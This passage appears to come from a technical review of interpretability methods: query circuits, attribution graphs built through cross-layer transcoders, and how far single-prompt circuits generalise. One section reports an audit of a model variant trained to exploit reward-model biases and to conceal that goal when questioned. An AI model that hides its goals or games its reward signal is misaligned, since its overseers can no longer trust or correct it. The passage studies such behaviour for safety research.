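The selection matters more for the claim that the circuit captures how the model answered, because choosing the closest match favours candidates whose errors happen to cancel. To check for this without changing the prompt, researchers could choose a circuit by its logit difference and then test whether it also reproduces the model's probability for each option, or test it with a different corrupted prompt. They could also hold back a few paraphrases to test the circuit on, since success on those would make a lucky match less likely.

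### Random and noisy candidates

To check whether any ten candidates would work as well, Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits for each prompt and kept the best. On the astronomy questions, the average NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Choosing among random circuits therefore can't explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges.

But random circuits are a weak baseline. A small random set of edges probably carries little information from the question to the output, so all ten circuits may score nearly the same, and choosing the best gains little. EAP-IG's candidates are more likely to change the output, and by different amounts, which leaves more to gain from choosing the best. Selection helped even random circuits when they had about 50,000 to 200,000 edges, where the best of ten beat the one circuit EAP-IG found from the original prompt.

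A harder control adds random noise to the original prompt's edge scores nine times, so the candidates are variations on a sensible circuit. Another randomly replaces 10% or 30% of the edges in the original prompt's circuit. Wu and Barez report that both had some success in finding small, faithful circuits for astronomy questions, but that paraphrases did better.

Part of the gain thus comes from making several attempts near a reasonable starting point, even without paraphrasing. Paraphrases do better than noise, which suggests that they contribute something more, and Wu and Barez attribute this to score changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. However, they tried only two levels of noise, so better-chosen noise might close some of the gap. The comparison with EAP-IG on the original prompt (5,000 edges against 200,000) doesn't separate these effects because it compares the best of ten attempts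 with a single attempt.

### Removing the circuit

To test whether each query circuit was necessary, Wu and Barez removed it and ran the remaining edges, called the complement circuit. On exam questions, the complements' NDF scores were about as low as those of randomly chosen circuits. Wu and Barez take this as evidence that the query circuits contain the critical information.

The complements were just as unfaithful when the circuits came from the weaker search methods. According to Wu and Barez, a poor circuit and its complement can both score low because neither is a precise combination of edges that can work alone. So we can't tell from a complement's low score whether the model relies on the circuit. A complement with a low NDF might also have overshot, and so still strongly favour the right answer.

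A more informative test would compare the damage from removing the query circuit with that from removing random circuits of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes comparisons with random circuits for both sufficiency and necessity. It also proposes a stricter test of whether the complement's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. Only one of four published circuits from trained models passed this stricter test. The indirect-object circuit failed, so the rest of GPT-2 small still contained information relevant to the task. A complement can contain such information even when its faithfulness is low.

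### The gender-bias test

The best evidence that differences in NDF aren't just luck comes from the gender-bias experiment on 32 prompts, which tested the circuits on a measure other than NDF. Ablating gender-related features from the circuit with the highest NDF of each prompt's ten reduced the bias more than ablating those from the circuit with the lowest (0.810 logits against 0.234). If the differences in NDF were pure luck, the two reductions should have been about equal. The number of gender-related features can't fully explain the gap, since the reduction per feature was also larger (0.073 logits against 0.014).

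Wu and Barez also ran a version that found one circuit for each prompt from the prompt alone, without choosing among candidates. They used all 50 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong bias, including those left out of the first version. In the 27 cases where the circuit's NDF was above 0.8, ablation reduced the bias by 0.912 logits, compared with 0.320 in the other 23. The high-NDF group had a slightly larger bias to begin with, but its reduction was also larger as a share of the starting bias, at about 27% compared with 10%.

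Both versions support NDF as a guide to which circuits contain features that affect the answer. They give less evidence of how much choosing the best of ten circuits inflates its score. Comparing the winner with the worst of the ten is an easy test, and comparing it with the runner-up or the original prompt's circuit would be a harder one. The prompts were also favourable, since more than half had a circuit with an NDF above 0.8 before anyone tried a paraphrase. Wu and Barez report no comparable test on exam questions, where the search depends much more on extra attempts.

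## Single-prompt graphs drawn through a replacement model

A query circuit consists of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, and researchers need further tools to find out what those edges carry. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published another way to explain a single answer. They train a substitute for part of the model, built from units that people can often interpret, and trace the answer through it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

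An attribution graph is a diagram drawn through a replacement model, which substitutes for the original model. It explains one output on one prompt, so it is a query-level circuit. It isn't a query circuit in Wu and Barez's sense, because most of its nodes don't exist in the original model.

### Features in place of neurons

The neurons in an MLP block are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The features of a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret, and only a few are active at a time. They describe what the model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computed that representation.

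A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so its features can stand in for the block's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

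$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimates and the true MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

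Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer.

To test how well the replacement works, Ameisen and colleagues substituted a transcoder for all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7% versus 11.5%).

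### Building a graph

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time can't explain much by itself, so the researchers adjust it to each prompt. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Replace each MLP output with the features' estimate of it.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token position, at their values in the original model. Do the same for the factors by which the model rescales vectors between blocks.
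3. Add error nodes, which supply whatever part of the MLP outputs the features failed to reconstruct.
4. Compute the effect of each node on the later features and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features with related roles by hand.

After the third step, the replacement's output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's, but this is not evidence for the explanation because the error nodes guarantee the match. If an MLP output is 3.0 and the features supply 2.4, the error node supplies 0.6. If the features supplied only 0.1, the error node would supply 2.9 and the final output would still be exact. A faithfulness score such as NDF would be 1 in both cases.

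In the fourth step, the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. The weight sums over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. All these routes are linear, so the effects on a feature add up to its total input. A feature for Texas might receive 2.0 from features for Dallas, 0.5 from features for the word "state" and 0.1 from an error node, for a total of 2.6. Patching effects in the original model don't add up so neatly. The price of this neatness is that the graph ignores any effect a feature has on where the heads attend.

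Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose one feature supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and a feature for Texas supplies 50% of that feature's input. The path from Texas through the first feature to "Austin" then has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. On one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes, whereas a threshold of 95% left 236.

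The researchers then label the remaining features and merge those that play the same role into groups called supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters here, so the three form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

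### From Dallas to Austin

After the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Separately, features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a third group that promotes that specific word. There is also a shortcut from the Dallas features directly to this third group.

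The labels simplify what the features respond to. One feature in the Texas group is active in passages about the state's law and government. Another feature is active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in the "Austin" group because it promotes that word.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself, after fixing the labels and groups. When they inhibited the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. The features that promote capitals in general stayed largely the same. When they inhibited the features for "capital", those capital-promoting features weakened while the Texas features hardly changed.

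They also replaced the Texas features with features for other places, which they took from prompts of the same form. For California, the source prompt asked about the state containing Oakland.

| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Top output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
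| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are the best evidence for the two-step route. If Haiku relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California shouldn't produce "Sacramento". The swaps don't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas rather than the memorised link. The results for places outside the United States are weaker evidence because those swaps needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into this circuit. Strong interventions can also push a model into states it doesn't normally reach.

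### How much the interventions test

Part of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features within that range must match the graph. If the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, inhibiting A will lower B whether or not the explanation is right. The effects on C and the word are the informative ones, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

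The experimenter also chooses the layer, and Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several and used the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse, because it usually changes whole groups of features and checks only the direction of the result. In one test on the sum 36 + 59, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should then have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

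In a broader check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In another experiment, they made the same changes in the original and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single link in an attribution graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of them.

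### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, partly because of the method's limits. They had not scaled it beyond about a hundred tokens, and each graph covers only one output token.

The most serious gap is that the method takes attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active just after the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the attention heads attended. The researchers later found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. Franco and colleagues' ACC++ addresses this gap.

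Researchers can't trace a graph back past an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to words in the prompt and the rest to error nodes. Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't tell from the graph what had triggered the refusal. Unusual prompts are likely to have this problem because the transcoder has learned fewer features for them.

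Sometimes an answer depends on a feature that is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in a conversation until a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, we have to explain why those features are off, but the graph contains only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". In the same case study, they predicted from the graph that activating a feature for unknown names would make Haiku refuse to answer, but it didn't. They say such failed predictions were uncommon.

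### Weights that hold for every prompt

The edges of an attribution graph change from prompt to prompt, but the transcoder's own weights don't. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already separated the two, splitting circuits into terms that depend on the input and terms that don't. For features $s$ and $t$ in layers $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$, Ameisen and colleagues compute the fixed part as

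$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

This weight is large when the vectors that $s$ adds to the residual stream line up with the direction that $t$ reads. Multiplying the weight by the activation of $s$ on a given prompt gives the part of the edge that doesn't pass through attention. In principle, a table of these weights would describe how features interact on any prompt.

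In practice, the table is full of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by the source's average activation when the target is active, giving more weight to cases where the target is strongly active:

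$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If two features are never active together, their TWERA is zero, however large $V_{st}$ is. If the source averages 4 when the target is active, a weight of 0.5 becomes 2. With this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

The corrected formula erases the strongest cases of inhibition, because a feature that always switches another one off is never active alongside it. It can also turn a tiny weight into one of the largest if the two features often occur together. Neither the original nor the corrected version includes routes through attention, which may carry much of what matters on a real prompt.

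The approach worked better on a narrow topic. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between the remaining features were interpretable. Features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5, as did features for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8. The route in the graph for 36 + 59 was therefore one case of a general pattern.

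Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can plot a feature's response to every possible input. Before they made these plots, they wrongly thought the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such errors to be worse for topics like refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

### When the replacement computes something else

A transcoder can match a block's output by a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a small network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons for each number:

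$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly this solution. He then made about 5% of the training examples the same list, $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises this list as a whole and outputs it:

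$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

On this list, the original network uses three neurons, one for each 1. The new feature alone can replace all three, so the penalty on active features favours it.

The original network and its replacement respond differently to a small change in the list. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and no other feature is active. On $p$, the new feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original network lowers the first output to 0.9 and leaves the other two at 1. In the replacement, the new feature's value drops to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs. An attribution graph for $p$ would therefore connect the second output to the first number, although that output doesn't depend on the first number in the original network. The error node would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

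Olah calls the note very preliminary. He suggests the problem may be limited because a transcoder has to match the model's state after each step, not just its final answer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. In the toy network, he removed most of the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original does. He doubts that matching these responses perfectly would be desirable in a real model, because some of them are side effects of superposition.

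Cross-layer transcoders may be able to diverge more from the model's computation, since their features can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model of logical operations with a known circuit. The transcoders turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but hid its intermediate steps. The researchers say in a blog post with the same title that they are adding case studies to make the claim more robust.

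This kind of error would remove steps from a graph, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step in the Dallas example. The shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" is harder to trust, because it could be a longer route that the transcoder compressed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their Copenhagen example, where the layer-by-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other but the cross-layer graph did not.

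### An audit of a model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on a variant of Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The variant avoids revealing this goal when asked. One of the supposed biases favours answers that encourage people to vote.

When a user asked about top law schools, the model listed five and then told the user to vote or, if they witnessed a crime, to call 9-1-1. The attribution graph for the first word of this digression contained features for reward-model biases, which received input from features that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

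In a less clear-cut example, a model trained to prefer chocolate in recipes answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The graph showed only a weak path from the bias features to this answer and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also built the preference into the model's handling of recipes. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "Vegetables".

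In both cases, the graph linked an odd output to a cause that the text didn't reveal. But the researchers already knew which biases the model had learned and chose prompts that brought them out. An auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't have that knowledge to guide the choice of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their current method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

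### Readable features or original edges

The main argument for attribution graphs is that people can read them. A list of 5,000 edges wouldn't show that Haiku had represented Texas. The graphs can also suggest mechanisms that nobody was looking for. For a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit", the graph included features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose a rhyming word only at the end of a line. When they injected features for a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

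Attribution graphs don't need a corrupted prompt either, which makes them easier to apply to any prompt a user types. However, comparing a prompt with a corrupted version cancels out what the two runs share. Without that comparison, the graph for a sum includes many features that only indicate that the prompt is about numbers, and researchers have to set these aside by hand.

Supporters can also point to work outside Anthropic. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues presents replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Replications help to show that the method works for other research groups, but in every replication the replacement model could still compute its answers differently from the original model.

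Query circuits avoid that objection because every edge belongs to the original model. They also cover attention, since edges into a head can affect where it attends. For the sarcoidosis question, an attribution graph might show only that the model copied the letter A from the list of options. A query circuit could include the edges that made the heads attend to that option, though it wouldn't label them.

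Another advantage is that the faithfulness score applies to exactly the edges in the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. The Dallas diagram doesn't show how much of the 98% the labelled groups would reproduce on their own.

Query circuits need no training beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. This training is done only once, whereas Best-of-N sampling repeats its search for every prompt.

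Staying in the original model is less of an advantage than it may seem, because the sufficiency test can put that model into an unusual state too. The sparse autoencoders that Wu and Barez used to label their gender-bias circuits are also trained approximations. Errors in the autoencoders' features could lead to wrong labels for a circuit, but they wouldn't change which edges it contains.

Researchers can also build attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, without training a replacement for the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues expect such graphs to yield plenty of insights. In their tests, though, transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons on measures of interpretability, even after the team discarded weakly active neurons.

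## How single-prompt circuits relate to a general circuit

A hypothetical model can reach the same kind of answer by two routes, using edge A on prompt 1 and edge B on prompt 2. The logit difference is 4 on both prompts. Patching the edge in use lowers it to 0, and patching the other edge changes nothing. Each edge has an average indirect effect of −2, so a search over both prompts returns the circuit {A, B}.

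This circuit is perfectly faithful on both prompts, but it doesn't describe the model's computation on either, because one of its edges is idle on each prompt. A model that needs both edges on every prompt would give the same circuit, and tests on the average don't distinguish the two models. Removing A from the circuit lowers the average logit difference from 4 to 2, so A passes the minimality test, and so does B. Researchers have to look at each prompt separately to find the idle edge.

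Now suppose that both routes end in a third edge, C. The query circuit is then {A, C} for prompt 1 and {B, C} for prompt 2. Researchers who want a general circuit could combine the two prompts in several ways:

| Method | Circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the edge scores | {A, B, C} | Works on both prompts, with an idle edge on each |
| Keep the edges that recur | {C} | Works on neither prompt, because nothing connects C to the input |
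| Group similar prompts and search within each group | {A, C} and {B, C} | Each works on its own group, but someone has to find the groups |

The result of averaging also depends on how many edges the circuit can have. If it can have only two, C ranks first with an average effect of −4, and A and B tie for second. The circuit then works on only one of the prompts.

### Averaging over two tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a real case of this kind, using a dataset that mixes addition prompts with prompts about objects in boxes. The circuit found on the mixed dataset was faithful on both tasks, although the circuits found on each task separately failed on the other task's prompts. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B.

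| Edges of the mixed circuit | Share |
|---|---|
| In both single-task circuits | 28% |
| Only in the addition circuit | 15% |
| Only in the box circuit | 55% |
| In neither | 2% |

The mixed circuit therefore resembles {A, B, C} in that it contains two sets of edges that partly overlap. It keeps only 43% of the addition circuit, yet it scores the same 0.92 on addition. The addition circuit probably had more edges than it needed, which left room for the other task. With a much smaller budget, there might not have been room for both tasks, and the mixture would have been easier to notice.

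The researchers got similar results with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other scoring methods. Between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the single-task circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that the model handles all the prompts in a dataset the same way.

### Variants of one task

A dataset for one task could unintentionally contain a mixture similar to that of additions and boxes. To look for this, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. In 136 comparisons between pairs of variants, they found a circuit from 600 prompts of one variant and tested it on 200 prompts of the other. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain.

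| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect one task, since 101 of the 136 pairs involve objects in boxes. The rule for failure is also strict. A circuit that scores 0.85 on a variant can count as a failure if the variant's own circuit scores 0.95, even though 0.85 would pass the usual 80% standard.

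The 86 one-way pairs don't necessarily involve separate mechanisms. Suppose a model uses edge A to add two numbers and needs both edges A and B to add three. The circuit for three numbers then works on both variants, but the circuit for two numbers doesn't work on three. The researchers accept that in such pairs one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. They regard the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

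Comparing the edges would not have identified the one-way pairs. Their median overlap was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way.

The differences between circuits can also be gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers compared circuits for finding the first, second and later objects in a list of eight. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. Circuits also transferred less well between positions that were further apart. There is therefore no obvious way to divide these prompts into groups.

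### Edges that recur

Researchers can look for edges that recur across circuits instead of averaging. Wu and Barez did this for a randomly chosen indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, using seven circuits of 500 edges each. One was the capability circuit, with edge scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. Another came from the chosen prompt alone, and five came from its "paraphrases", which on this task are other prompts from the dataset.

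All seven circuits shared 66 edges, or 13% of each circuit. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the chosen prompt, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them. If the circuits were random selections from the model's 32,491 edges, any two would share about 8 edges, and all seven would almost certainly share none.

Across more prompts, Wu and Barez found an average overlap of around 0.3 between query circuits and the capability circuit, and 30–50% of a query circuit's edges were also in the capability circuit. These figures are compatible because overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. For example, two 500-edge circuits that share 231 edges have 769 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 231 / 769 = 0.30, although 46% of each circuit's edges are also in the other.

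Wu and Barez wanted to know whether Best-of-N sampling picks circuits that happen to produce the right token or finds variants of a common mechanism. They consider the 66 edges preliminary support for a common mechanism. The count rules out random selection, but EAP-IG might give these edges high scores on almost any prompt. Wu and Barez have some evidence against this. In plots of edge scores from four layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the scores for indirect-object prompts looked similar to one another and different from those for astronomy questions. Counting how many of the 66 edges also appear in circuits for other tasks would be a more direct test.

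Even if all 66 edges belong to the task, they may not form a general circuit. Like edge C, they might work only together with edges that vary from prompt to prompt. Running the 66 edges alone on many prompts would show whether they are sufficient.

At least half of a query circuit's edges are missing from the capability circuit, and these edges are also hard to interpret. Some may reflect how the model handled that particular prompt, while others may be there because scores from a single prompt are noisy. The edge budget also creates differences, since an edge that ranks 490th on one prompt and 510th on average is in only one of the circuits, although its importance hardly changed.

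### Nodes that recur

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures recurrence on a larger scale, with six tasks, 1,000 prompts for each task, and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers treated circuits as sets of nodes, not edges. For each prompt $i$, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest scores as the circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every node that appears in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. They then calculated how much of a typical prompt's circuit the task's circuit covers:

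$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose the circuits for three prompts are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. With $P$ at 50%, the task's circuit is {1, 2, 3}, because those nodes appear in at least two of the three circuits. It covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the prompts' circuits, so reuse is 67%.

The researchers did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, which they call the component level, and once with single MLP neurons. At the component level, median reuse with $P$ at 50% was 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP. At the neuron level, it was 3.9% for EAP-IG and 4.5% for RelP.

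The high component-level figure is less impressive than it looks, because there are few components to choose from. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG task circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit contains about 23 components. If each prompt's circuit consisted of 22 randomly chosen MLP blocks and one random head, every block would still appear in about 85% of the circuits. That is often enough to include it in the task's circuit, and reuse would be about 96%.

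Stricter thresholds make this kind of chance agreement unlikely. When a component had to appear in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts, mean reuse with EAP-IG was still 38.5%, so some components do recur across a whole task. Neuron reuse, however, had fallen to almost zero by $P = 85\%$.

### Whether the recurring part belongs to the task

A part that recurs on every addition prompt may also recur on every other kind of prompt. The researchers tested for this by setting the activations in a task's circuit to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses, in percentage points, when they ablate the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$, with $\mathcal{T}$ the set of all six tasks, is

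$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 79, the gap is 1 point. The addition circuit then matters for addition, but only about as much as the other circuits do.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
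| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the component level, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. Zeroing whole MLP blocks is crude, so the researchers repeated the test with mean ablation, and the gap between the two for EAP-IG was still only 1.6 points.

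In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. These shared components seem to do general work that the model needs for almost any prompt.

Addition was partly an exception. The researchers compared tasks in pairs, using only components that appeared on every prompt. They ablated the components that the two circuits shared and, separately, those that only one circuit had. On every other task, ablating the shared components did the most damage. But the components exclusive to addition accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

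The neuron-level circuits were much more task-specific, with almost no overlap between tasks except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Ablating the neurons in a task's circuit considerably reduced performance on most tasks, but had no effect on accuracy on the indirect-object task. These neurons may therefore be a useful common core for some tasks, but they made up only a few percent of each prompt's circuit.

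Using sparse features instead of neurons didn't resolve this trade-off. The researchers tried circuits of sparse-autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, where they were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The lack of specificity at the component level can be consistent with the mixed-task experiment, where the circuits for addition and boxes failed on each other's prompts. That experiment tested whether a circuit was sufficient for the other task, while the specificity gap measures whether it was necessary. If two tasks need the same MLP blocks but different heads, ablating either circuit damages both tasks, yet neither circuit alone can do the other's task. The mixed-task experiment also selected edges. Two circuits can contain the same MLP block but connect it to different heads, and a comparison of nodes alone misses that difference.

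*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also offers a more favourable view of overlap, in which models may generalise well because they reuse the same parts for many purposes. Those common parts would then be worth studying for their own sake, but that wouldn't make them an explanation of addition. An earlier study found that GPT-2 Medium reuses 78% of the heads in its indirect-object circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a common algorithm. To support that interpretation, researchers would also need to show that unrelated tasks don't use the same heads.

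### Tracing what drives attention

If prompts fall into groups, researchers could look for one general circuit per group. Franco and colleagues compared thousands of query-level circuits from their method ACC++, which traces why attention heads attend where they do. When a head at position $d$ decides how much to take from position $s$, it first computes a score:

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k (x_d^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

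Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix made from the head's weights. The right-hand side uses singular value decomposition to split $\Omega$ into simple parts. Part $k$ contributes to the head's score when the residual stream has a component along $u_k$ at one position and along $v_k$ at the other, and $\sigma_k$ scales that contribution. The softmax function then turns the head's scores for all the available positions into attention weights that sum to 1.

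The residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score is also a sum, with one contribution from each earlier component through each channel. ACC++ uses this to build a circuit:

1. Start from the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer.
2. For each attention head among them, list the contributions to its score from every earlier component and channel.
3. Rank these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
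4. Remove them from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the "signals" and become edges of the circuit.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that sent these signals, until there are no more heads to trace.

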